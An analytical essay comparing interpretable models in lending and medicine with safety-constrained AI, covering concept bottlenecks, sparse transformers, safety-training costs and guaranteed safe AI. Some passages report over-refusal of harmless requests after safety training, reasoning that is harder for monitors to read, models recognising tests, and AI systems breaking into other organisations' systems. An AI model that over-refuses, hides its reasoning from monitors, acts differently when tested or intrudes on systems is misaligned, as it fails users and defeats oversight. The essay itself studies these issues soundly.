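Rudin doesn't think counterfactuals are enough for high-stakes decisions. The smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person, since one applicant can easily pay off $1,000 and another can't. A counterfactual also doesn't help a loan officer who knows something that isn't in the data, such as that the late payment happened while the applicant was in hospital. With a scorecard, she can see how many points the applicant lost for the late payment and decide how many to disregard.

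Under the court's ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret can't simply refuse to give one. It has to show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The ruling therefore puts more pressure on models that are black boxes because their owners keep them secret than on models too complicated to follow.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Developers will have to make these systems transparent enough for the companies that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Legislators have postponed the high-risk requirements for uses such as credit scoring to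 December 2027. Lenders will still be able to use boosted trees then if they can provide the required information.

### Rudin's two proposals

All these duties to explain take effect after a company has chosen its model. Rudin proposed two rules about the choice. The stricter one would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model exists that performs equally well. A company that sold a black box anyway would be accountable for it, and Rudin suggests that the sale could count as false advertising.

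This would threaten the business of selling secret predictions, so Rudin also proposes paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model, which they would then release to the public. She expects this to appeal to academics and charitable foundations, one of which developed the Public Safety Assessment.

Rudin's weaker proposal would let companies use black boxes but make them report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Buyers and regulators could then judge whether the black box's advantage was worth its opacity. Companies would also have to try interpretable methods, and those that did so carelessly would risk public criticism.

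Rudin acknowledges that her stricter rule could discourage companies from useful work if it applied too broadly. The phrase "same level of performance" also weakens the rule. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.79 on a lender's data and boosted trees have 0.80, a literal reading permits the boosted trees. The best black boxes usually have a small lead on tabular data, so the rule read this way would seldom affect a lender. A regulator could ban black boxes whose lead was below some margin, such as 0.02, but would have to decide how much accuracy borrowers and lenders should give up.

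Test accuracy can also be the wrong thing to compare. The pneumonia network was much more accurate than logistic regression, so the rule would have allowed a hospital to use it, even though the researchers had rejected it as too dangerous.

It would also be hard to prove that no equally accurate interpretable model exists. A company can only show that the ones it tried did worse. CORELS and RiskSLIM can rule out a better rule list or scorecard on the training data, but other classes of model would always remain untested. If a researcher later finds a better interpretable model, the rule would need to specify whether the company must replace its black box and how soon.

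Companies could get around the reporting rule by testing a weak interpretable model. A lender could truthfully report that its boosted trees were far more accurate than logistic regression, without trying an EBM. Outsiders couldn't easily expose this, because they don't have the lender's data. To prevent it, a regulator could specify which methods to test and let an independent auditor repeat the comparison.

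The reporting rule still seems much more practical than the ban. A lender that has already prepared its data could add an EBM to its tests with little extra work. If logistic regression is already the industry's reference model, many lenders probably have half of the comparison. A regulator that collected these reports from many lenders would soon have much better evidence about the accuracy gap than researchers can get from a few public loan datasets.

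Neither proposal is part of the GDPR, the AI Act or the US federal rules on credit and medical devices. Idaho has gone further than most places in limiting secrecy. A 2019 state law requires builders of pretrial risk scores to open their data and documentation to public inspection, and doesn't let them use trade secrecy to withhold this information from defendants. A company could still sell courts a model with thousands of decision trees under such a law, provided it published them all.

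## What built-in constraints cost large neural networks

A lender working with tabular data can replace its black box with an interpretable model. That option doesn't exist for photographs or text, so a developer who wants a system that people can check has to constrain the neural network itself. Some constraints make part of the network's computation readable, and others restrict what it does, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers have measured the downsides of several of these constraints, although most were testing their own methods.

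### Prototypes and concepts

The bird classifier that Rudin describes is ProtoPNet, which she and others introduced in 2019. It starts with an ordinary convolutional network, which turns a photograph into a seven-by-seven grid with a list of numbers for each square. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes for each species, each of which is the list for one square of a training photograph. For each prototype, it finds the most similar square in the new photograph. It then multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each species. For example, if the head in a new photograph has a similarity of 5 to a known cardinal's head, the wing has a similarity of 3 to a known cardinal's wing, and the weights are 1.2 and 1, then the cardinal's score is 5 × 1.2 + 3 × 1, or 9.

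A user can judge whether the matching patches look alike but can't see why the network rates them as similar, because the similarity is a distance between numbers that the network learned. In the original tests on 200 bird species, adding prototypes to a network lowered its accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points.

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. Such a network first predicts human-named concepts, such as wing color, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. If the second step is linear, the model works like a scorecard whose inputs come from a neural network. A user who notices a wrong concept can correct it and get a new prediction.

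Koh and colleagues' ordinary network misclassified 17.5 percent of birds, while their concept model misclassified 19.9 percent with its two steps trained together and about 24 percent with the steps trained separately. On knee X-rays, though, the concept models were at least as accurate as the ordinary network, probably because the concepts were signs that radiologists already use to grade arthritis.

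A concept bottleneck loses accuracy when its list of concepts leaves out something the prediction needs. If two species differ only in the curve of the beak and no concept covers it, the second step can't tell them apart. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a later variant that adds unnamed concepts learned by the network. These can carry the missing information, but they make part of the prediction opaque again.

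Somebody also has to label the concepts, and labeling 112 of them in 6,000 photographs takes 672,000 judgements. Li and Huai (2026) write in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* that this work limits how widely people use concept bottlenecks. A language model can do the labeling, but then the developer has to allow for its mistakes.

*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) lists several concept bottleneck models for text, including Text Bottleneck Models, which classify documents. Writing the next word of any possible text could take thousands of concepts, while deciding whether a film review is positive may take only a few.

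### A language model with 33,000 concepts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept bottleneck just before the output. To get enough concepts, the company built a pipeline that extracted more than 33,000 of them from millions of documents and then labeled over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text.

Before Steerling chooses a token, it splits its internal state into three parts, so the score for each candidate token is a sum:

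score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

If the text so far is "The voters went to the", the word "polls" might have a score of 10. Named concepts might contribute 6 points, mostly from "state elections", while unnamed concepts contribute 3 and the remainder 1. These contributions add up exactly to the score, so this step needs no post-hoc explanation, and a user can weaken a concept to make the model less likely to use it. But the step from the text to the concepts is still an ordinary, opaque network. Guide Labs itself calls Steerling "not a fully transparent model".

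Madsen and colleagues report that the share of the scores coming from concepts rises with scale. Their measure includes unnamed concepts, so a higher share does not necessarily mean that named concepts contribute more. If the named concepts in the example contributed 1 point and the unnamed ones 8, the share would still be 90 percent.

A forum post that shares the announcement's title, *Steerling-8B*, warns that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the labeled concepts don't affect its decisions. The exact sum partly answers this worry, because whatever a concept adds to the sum changes the score. But it doesn't show that the part labeled "state elections" is active only when the text is about elections.

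### Guide Labs' claim of a fixed cost

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the technical report, claims that interpretability costs a small fixed amount that doesn't grow with scale. To test this, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation. One kind predicts the next token. The other, called a diffusion model, learns to fill in blanked-out tokens, and Steerling is of this kind. In each case, the best loss followed a scaling law of the same form as OpenAI's from 2020, k × C^(−a). These are the values of a:

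| Kind of model | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.072 |

Guide Labs' summary describes the lines with and without concepts as parallel, but these exponents differ, with the interpretable models improving faster. Over a thousandfold increase in computation, their loss relative to the ordinary models' would fall by about 7 percent for next-token models and 12 percent for diffusion models. If that continued, the interpretable models would eventually outperform the ordinary ones, which is hard to believe.

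Madsen and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to the list of concepts, which is the same length for every model. The concept module therefore takes up about 89 percent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, but only about 4 percent in Steerling. This put the smallest interpretable models at an unusual disadvantage, which made the later improvement look steeper. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty didn't grow over this range of model sizes, but weaker evidence that it has become constant.

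With a scaling exponent of 0.06, an interpretable model whose loss was 2 percent higher than a black box's at every scale would need roughly 40 percent more computation at every scale to catch up. Madsen and colleagues' computation figures also leave out the work of labeling a trillion tokens.

Guide Labs also compared Steerling with other developers' models on seven benchmarks:

| Model | Computation compared with Steerling | Average score |
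|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 |
| LLaDA 8B (a diffusion model) | about 2× | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 |

Steerling's lead over LLaMA 2 comes entirely from the two math benchmarks. On grade-school word problems, it scores 44.4 and LLaMA 2 scores 13.1, but Guide Labs had given Steerling extra training on text with more code and math. On the other five benchmarks, LLaMA 2 averages 64.0 and Steerling 61.8.

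The models in the table were trained on different data, so their scores can't show how much the concept module reduces ability. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, would be a much better comparison. All of these figures come from Guide Labs, and no outside group seems to have checked them.

### Networks made mostly of zeros

Steerling's inner layers are as unreadable as any other network's. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the inner layers readable too. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code, and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few enough connections for a person to trace.

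One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model used 12 parts and nine connections to do this. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

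To find such circuits, Gao and colleagues removed as many parts of the network as they could while it still did the task well. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. When the researchers removed only the circuit, the model did the task badly, which is good evidence that it used the circuit.

Gao and colleagues also predicted a mistake by reading a circuit. In another task, the model had to tell whether it was inside a list within a list, which it did by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had read, also failed on them.

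*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested one of OpenAI's sparse models and found readable meanings for a substantial fraction of its individual nonzero weights. The same method didn't work nearly as well on ordinary networks.

Gao and colleagues estimate that these readable sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability. OpenAI's 2020 scaling law gives a rough idea of how far they would trail ordinary models given equal computation. By that law, a sparse model's loss would be about 26 percent higher if it needs 100 times more computation, and about 41 percent higher if it needs 1,000 times more. OpenAI fitted the law to ordinary text, so the figures for Python code could be quite different.

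Sparse networks are inefficient partly because of hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion on anything else, and a sparse network's scattered weights don't form solid blocks. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they think sparse networks can never be as efficient as ordinary ones.

The team also hasn't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable. Even at this size, each of three circuits took a researcher about a day to understand, though the team had chosen them because they looked simple. The team considers it infeasible to build a leading model this way.

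Gao and colleagues hope instead to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. For example, they could train a sparse model to match an ordinary model's computations on one important subject, such as deception. The sparse model would be a post-hoc explanation, so Rudin's objection to such explanations would apply.

### What safety training costs

Developers mostly constrain a model's behavior through extra training, without changing its structure. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces research on the alignment tax to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic. Early studies of the tax looked at reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), this training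 made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general questions. Merging models reduced the loss but didn't remove it.

In 2022 Anthropic researchers reported that such training lowered their small models' scores on standard tests, but not those of their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

The question came up again with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the set five times. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, had a short, fixed passage of thinking before each refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long chains of thought. Huang and colleagues then tested the models on math and science problems and on 1,000 new harmful questions:

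| Model | Average accuracy on math and science | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 31 points, more than the model had gained from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

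These losses may have as much to do with the training method as with safety. Every DirectRefusal example trains the model to stop thinking almost immediately, and a model that does the same on a math problem will perform badly. Training on short answers to harmless questions would have shown how much of the 31 points came from shorter thinking. The DirectRefusal training took just ten minutes on eight chips, so a developer who spent more effort could probably do much better.

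The loss of accuracy also varied between models. On a DeepSeek model of the same size, SafeChain lowered accuracy on science questions by only 1 point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. On a third model, LIMO, accuracy fell by 8 points and harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

### Keeping reasoning intact

Later methods try to avoid this loss, for example by freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on safety and reasoning together and adjusts each training step in which the two conflict.

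In a network with only two weights, raising the first weight might improve reasoning, while the best step for safety would lower the first weight by 3 and raise the second by 4. The method cancels the change to the first weight and keeps the change to the second. This shortens the step from 5 units to 4, so the model becomes safer more slowly, but its reasoning shouldn't get worse. The protection for reasoning is only approximate, and it holds only for small steps and for the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

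Sun and colleagues tested the method on three smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The general score is an average over tests of math, coding and knowledge. The last two columns show how often the model responded safely to WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around safety training:

| Parameters | General score before | General score after | Safe responses before | Safe responses after |
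|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 | 56.0% | 98.0% |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 53.2% | 98.4% |
| 14 billion | 73.3 | 73.8 | 56.0% | 100% |

They also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and its score on a knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3. These losses are far smaller than those in the *Safety Tax* study, although some individual scores fell by more than the averages did. The 7-billion-parameter model, for example, dropped from 39.8 to 33.7 on a coding test.

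The larger drawback was that the trained models refused more harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested the models with harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7 percent of them. One trained version refused 47.7 percent, and its safety scores suggest that it is the trained model in the table. Extra training on harmless requests lowered the refusal rate to 22.3 percent, and the average safety score fell by about 3 points.

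Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, since researchers choose these requests to be confusing. But a model that refuses more harmless requests has become less useful, even if it solves math problems as well as before. A study that measures the safety tax only with reasoning tests would miss this loss.

### Reasoning that becomes harder to read

A reasoning model's chain of thought is in ordinary language, so people can read it. Developers also use automated monitors to check it for signs of misbehavior. Monitoring works only as long as the text reveals enough about what the model is doing.

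OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, as quoted by The Stack, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But if the flagging system relied on the models' reasoning, Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning reveals less.

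OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The overview doesn't quantify that compute or how much ability Astra would lose if its reasoning had to be as readable as Sol's.

Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, a more efficient design that passes data through the same layers several times. The safety experts in the article worry that other companies will copy this design and take it further, until nobody can follow how a model reasons, though they don't necessarily blame it for Astra's less readable reasoning.

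If opaque designs become more efficient, developers will have to give up more to keep reasoning readable, even if readable models don't get any worse. Explainable boosting machines similarly fell further behind the best models when tabular foundation models improved.

### Fixed, shrinking and growing costs

A constraint that costs two points today might still cost two points on a much larger model. It might cost ten, or nothing once researchers have improved the method. The only way to tell whether the cost grows with scale is to apply the same method to models of different sizes, which Sun and colleagues did for their own method and several others. These are some of the changes in general score after safety training:

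| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVeR² | +1.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| PPO (general-purpose reinforcement learning) | −1.8 | −3.4 | −1.1 |
| STAR-1 | −2.5 | −4.0 | −4.6 |
| Alpha-Align | −2.0 | −5.5 | −9.0 |

The performance loss from Alpha-Align clearly grew with model size and the loss from STAR-1 grew somewhat, while the other two methods show no consistent trend. The effect of model size on this loss therefore depends on the safety training method, at least over this range. Sun and colleagues had a reason to tune their own method most carefully, and a model with 14 billion parameters is small by current standards, so an independent test on larger models could give a different ranking.

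Research seems to have reduced how much performance models lose to safety training. In 2025, DirectRefusal lowered scores by 31 points, while in 2026, SAVeR² lowered them by less than one point on average at each of the three model sizes. The improvement is hard to measure exactly because the two studies used different models and tests, and some of the loss now takes the form of refusals. Still, the gap is so large that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

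There is less evidence about interpretability. Guide Labs' experiments make it unlikely that the penalty for a concept bottleneck near the output grows rapidly with model size, at least up to the largest models that it trained both with and without one. Nobody has similar data for sparse transformers at larger scales. They may continue to need 100 times the computation of an ordinary model, but even a constant multiple becomes unaffordable for large models. It would turn a $10,000 training run into a $1 million one, which a large company could easily pay for, and a $100 million run into a $10 billion one.

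## Whether the precedent carries over to safety-constrained AI

Nobody has built most of the proposed kinds of safety-constrained AI at the scale of the leading systems, so people have to estimate the proposals' chances from other technologies, such as interpretable models. The comparison is an inference, because writers on constrained AI mostly argue from engineering and economics rather than from the record of interpretable models such as credit scores and rule lists.

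### The hopeful reading

An optimist would point out that DARPA assumed a conflict between accuracy and explainability without data, and that good interpretable models are probably only slightly less accurate than black boxes on noisy tabular data. Developers may be overestimating the safety tax in the same way, before anyone has tried hard to reduce it. If so, constrained systems could match unconstrained ones on well-defined tasks, and the law could require them where a small gap remained.

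Guaranteed safe AI fits this reading best. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) uses the name for systems that add three parts to an AI. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, including how uncertain those effects are. A verifier uses the world model to check each output against the specification, and must approve the output before it can affect anything. The result is a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

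One of their examples is using a language model to translate software from C to Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors common in C programs. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain security holes. The world model describes which inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. If the verifier can't prove that a translation meets the specification, nobody runs it.

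The language model remains a black box. Rudin wants people to be able to follow the model itself, whereas safety-constrained AI requires them to understand only the parts around it. They don't need to read the proofs, since Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof.

The constraint still rules out some correct translations. Say the language model translates 95 of 100 programs correctly and the verifier can prove 80 of those correct. Without the verifier, the customer gets 95 good programs and five bad ones, and doesn't know which are which. With it, she gets 80 programs she can rely on and has to pay someone to translate the other 20. A bank would probably want the verifier, but a video game company probably wouldn't.

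Dalrymple and colleagues argue, but have not yet demonstrated, that this research could plausibly produce guarantees "while remaining competitive with AI systems without such guarantees". Their main economic argument is that developers could spread the cost of the guarantees over many systems. Thorough testing has to start again with each new AI, which gives companies a reason to cut corners, but a good specification and verifier would be reusable. For example, if they cost $50 million to develop and $1 million to apply to each system, and testing costs $6 million per system, the guarantee becomes the cheaper option after ten systems.

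Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proving even simple properties of software currently takes a great deal of highly specialised work. They hope that AI systems too limited to be dangerous will do most of it. Better algorithms such as CORELS partly solved a similar problem for interpretable models.

In the same paper, Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that it may be much easier to write a world model people can understand than to build an understandable policy that performs well, a policy being whatever turns a situation into a decision. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. In lending, the policy is probably the simpler of the two. A scorecard is a readable policy that fits on a page, while a model of why people lose their jobs, fall ill and miss payments would be enormous. The good results of scorecards are therefore weak evidence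 for guaranteed safe AI, and the failure to find readable models for images is weak evidence against it.

Civil engineering is a more encouraging precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, and better theory has since cut failures to less than 0.4 percent per decade. Having to calculate loads doesn't put a bridge builder at a competitive disadvantage today, because all of its competitors have to calculate them too.

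### Dividing up the work, or removing the agent

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, had earlier proposed an Open Agency Architecture. *Gaia Network* summarises it as a plan in which people use AI systems just short of human-level generality to build a detailed simulation of the world. They then train another AI inside the simulation and formally verify there that it respects broad human preferences and avoids catastrophes. Davidad wrote in a 2024 note added to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* that his newer programme, Safeguarded AI, had largely replaced this draft, though he still considers the new programme an open agency architecture.

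The term comes from Eric Drexler, whose essay *The Open Agency Model* makes a stronger claim about competitiveness. Drexler would give planning, decision-making, execution and auditing to separate systems, as a large organisation gives them to separate departments. He argues that if they were merged into one opaque process, "the costs would be high, and any gains in simplicity would be illusory." If he is right, the safe design is at no competitive disadvantage. But he limits the claim to slow projects that need many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and says the model fits less well where one person makes fast decisions, as in driving.

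A common objection is that dividing an AI into separate systems doesn't remove the dangerous part. If each system is weak, they may not be able to do the hard work together. If one of them, most likely the planner, is as capable as a general AI, its developers still have to make it safe, which was the original problem.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would instead build AI that isn't an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that helps people understand things but doesn't pursue goals of its own. The paper aims for a "safer, yet still useful" alternative to the AI agents companies are now building. Being useful is a lower standard than being competitive, since a system can be useful without being good enough for people to choose it over an agent.

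The paper also suggests using a Scientist AI as a guardrail on other companies' agents, which could preserve more of the agents' ability. The guardrail might estimate the risk of each action an agent proposes and block the dangerous ones. The agent would lose time only when the guardrail is wrong, but small error rates add up over long tasks. If the guardrail wrongly blocks 2 percent of harmless actions and a task takes 50 actions, it will interrupt 64 percent of such tasks at least once. To reduce that to 5 percent, it would have to wrongly block no more than about one harmless action in a thousand.

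### Why buyers may prefer the unconstrained system

On the pessimistic reading, people adopt whatever does the most for them, and constrained systems will do less. The essayist Gwern makes this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* about "tool AIs", which only classify, predict or advise, while people approve and carry out every action. He expects them to be "less intelligent, efficient, and economically valuable" than agents that act on their own.

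An agent that fixes a program in 200 steps might take 20 minutes alone. If a person has to spend one minute approving each step, the job takes three hours and 40 minutes, and the person can do nothing else in that time. Gwern's claim about intelligence rests on his view that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems, solved by choosing actions and learning from the results. Even a system that only makes predictions could do better if it chose which data to look at or ran an experiment, and a pure tool can't do either.

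One could reply that current systems get most of their intelligence from learning to predict a fixed collection of text, which doesn't require them to act. The ability to act could then be a fairly small addition, and developers could leave it out where they didn't need it without losing much knowledge. But a customer who wants the program fixed would still lose the hours that a system able to act would have saved.

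Gwern's objection applies only partly to guaranteed safe AI, because the verifier is a program. It restricts which actions an AI takes without stopping it from acting, and it could approve 200 steps in seconds if it could prove them safe. That makes it more commercially promising than human approval, provided someone can write the specification.

The market has so far moved toward agents, as Gwern expected. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies a book on the dangers of advanced AI, companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. The history of interpretable models has no real counterpart to this, because a scorecard and a boosted ensemble both give the loan officer a number and leave the rest of the job to her.

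Paul Christiano's account of the alignment tax in *Current work in AI alignment* (2020) helps explain the difficulties constrained systems face. He distinguishes whether an AI is trying to do what people want from whether it is good at doing it. He thinks AI may become more competent with time, while the problem of alignment is likely to persist. Customers notice incompetence at once and pay for more competent systems, but they may not notice that a capable system has the wrong aim.

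According to the EA Forum's entry on the alignment tax, Christiano distinguishes two responses to it. People can find ways to pay the tax, for example by persuading companies or helping them coordinate, or they can reduce it, either by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing ones easier to align. Interpretable modeling made most of its progress by reducing the tax, as when EBMs recovered much of the accuracy that logistic regression had given up. Getting people to pay was harder, and Rudin's proposals for regulation, for example, were not adopted.

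Christiano's framework leads to pessimism if we also assume that companies will give up almost nothing for safety, which is plausible for some purchases. A business might compare an agent that completes 70 out of 100 jobs with a safer one that completes 65. If an employee needs an hour to repair each failure, the safer agent adds five hours of work per hundred jobs. The business will accept this only if it sees some benefit from the safety constraint.

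### Reasons to reject the comparison

The comparison may also be flawed, partly because interpretability and safety are different properties. Dalrymple and colleagues call interpretability a useful tool but say it doesn't provide the strong assurances of formal verification. A judge can memorise the three-rule arrest model and still use it unjustly. An AI that nobody can interpret could still be safe if it can act only through a verifier.

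Test results are also less informative for advanced AI. A credit model uses the same formula during a test as afterwards, so if its AUC falls, it is usually because the borrowers have changed. Some AI systems show signs of recognising when they are being tested, and could behave differently when they do. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its November model showed more such signs than the version released in September. Testing can miss a lot even without deception. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

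Lending models and advanced AI also differ in how bad the worst failure could be. Average accuracy is a sensible measure for loans because a lender can absorb thousands of small mistakes and correct its model next year, but it's a poor measure when one failure might be irreversible. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI's warning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. A scorecard doesn't raise this concern, because a bank can replace it at any time.

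These differences rule out any inference from "interpretable models are accurate" to "constrained AI will be safe". They do less damage to the economic comparison. Whether people will buy a restricted product when an unrestricted one does slightly more is a question about buyers, and the buyers are often the same banks and hospitals. Here, too, the two cases differ in ways that matter:

| | Interpretable models for tables | Safety-constrained general-purpose AI |
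|---|---|---|
| What people restrict | The form of the model | Mostly actions, outputs, training or release |
| Who bears the harm | Mainly the applicant, defendant or patient | Users, but also outsiders who never chose the product |
| Whether the buyer sees the benefit | Often, in reasons for refusals and errors that experts can spot | Yes if the AI follows instructions better, hardly at all if it prevents a rare disaster |
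| How noisy the task is | Usually very noisy | Often not noisy, as in programming and mathematics |
| How broad the use is | One prediction per model | Thousands of tasks, many of them unplanned |
| How fast the rival improves | Slowly, by perhaps 0.01 or 0.02 in AUC with a new generation | Quickly, with new leading models every few months |

Safety-constrained AI has an advantage over interpretable models because its constraints can apply to what it does rather than what it learns. An interpretable model has to be simple enough to read, which can limit what it learns. A developer who restricts only an AI's actions can keep the whole network and lose only what the AI would have achieved through the forbidden actions.

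Programming is less noisy than predicting loan defaults, which both hurts and helps the case for safety-constrained AI. Noise hides much of a complex model's advantage in predicting defaults, while a better programming model visibly completes more jobs. But a verifier can prove now that a translated program is correct, whereas no one can check on the day of a loan application whether the borrower will default.

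The breadth of a general system mostly makes safety constraints harder to apply. A bank would need a new specification for nearly every task it gave the system, and many tasks, such as writing a tactful letter, have no mathematical definition of success. However, some restrictions, such as blocking an agent's access to the internet, cover every task at once. Dalrymple and colleagues mention remote kill switches and geofencing, which confines a system to certain places, as partial measures that would be worth having even if their larger programme failed.

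Rapid improvement in rival systems puts safety-constrained AI at a serious disadvantage. If a bank takes a year to validate an interpretable model, the competing black boxes will have barely improved, but a general AI system delayed by a year could have to compete with several newer generations of systems.

The largest problem may be that the people harmed by an AI system aren't always the ones who chose it. According to the list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed between July and September 2026 that their AI had broken into other organisations' systems, mostly during tests. The victims weren't customers who could have picked a more careful supplier. Defendants don't choose COMPAS either, and the market for such risk scores has done little to reward simpler ones.

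### Balancing a power grid

The table looks more favorable for some bounded tasks, such as grid balancing, where an operator has to match electricity supply to demand at every moment without overloading any line. Dalrymple and colleagues mention power grids only as infrastructure that their methods could help secure, so the application to balancing is an inference. The numbers here are invented.

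A city needs 1,000 megawatts. A distant plant produces power at $20 per megawatt-hour, but the line from it can carry only 600 megawatts. A plant in the city charges $50. An unconstrained AI fills the line and buys the remaining 400 megawatts locally, for a total of

600 × $20 + 400 × $50 = $32,000 per hour

The constrained system has a world model of how power flows through the network, including a possible forecasting error of 30 megawatts on the line. Its specification requires the line to stay within its limit despite that error. The verifier therefore rejects the first schedule and accepts one with 570 megawatts from the distant plant:

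570 × $20 + 430 × $50 = $32,900 per hour

The safety tax is $900 an hour, or 2.8 percent. If overloading the line would cause a $50 million blackout, the margin pays for itself as long as it prevents at least one every six years. Better forecasting would reduce the tax. If the forecast error were only 10 megawatts, the operator would give up only 10 megawatts of cheap power, at an extra cost of $300 an hour.

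Most rows of the table favor the constrained system here. The restriction applies to the schedule, so the AI that proposes it can be arbitrarily complex. The line has a definite limit, and although demand is noisy, the verifier can allow for the whole likely range without predicting exact demand. Households and hospitals would suffer most from a blackout, but the operator would be blamed and already has to follow reliability rules. The operator can therefore see the value of paying for the constrained system, and a rival AI that ignored the rules would be hard to sell.

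The rival also can't keep improving indefinitely. With these plants and this line, no schedule can cost less than $32,000, so the constrained system's schedule will never cost over $900 more than the rival's. Most bounded tasks have a similar limit, but running the company's software department does not. The limit holds only while the task stays narrow. A more general AI might cut costs by persuading factories to run at night, and the specification would then have to cover what it may promise them.

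An operator that sets schedules hours ahead has time to verify them, but it also has to correct imbalances within seconds, so it might have to verify the correction rule in advance instead of each correction. It also couldn't just switch off a faulty controller. For systems of this kind, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a trustworthy backup and continuous checks for signs that the world model is wrong. Even then, the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If a hacker falsifies the readings from the line, the line can overheat even though the proof is valid.

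### What companies gave up in 2026

The companies that build leading AI systems don't have such a low ceiling or such clear rules, and their decisions in 2026 show how much restraint they accepted while competing. In February Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

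The pessimistic reading predicts this, but Anthropic's conduct was more cautious than its policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. So a company can accept one long delay while refusing to promise another.

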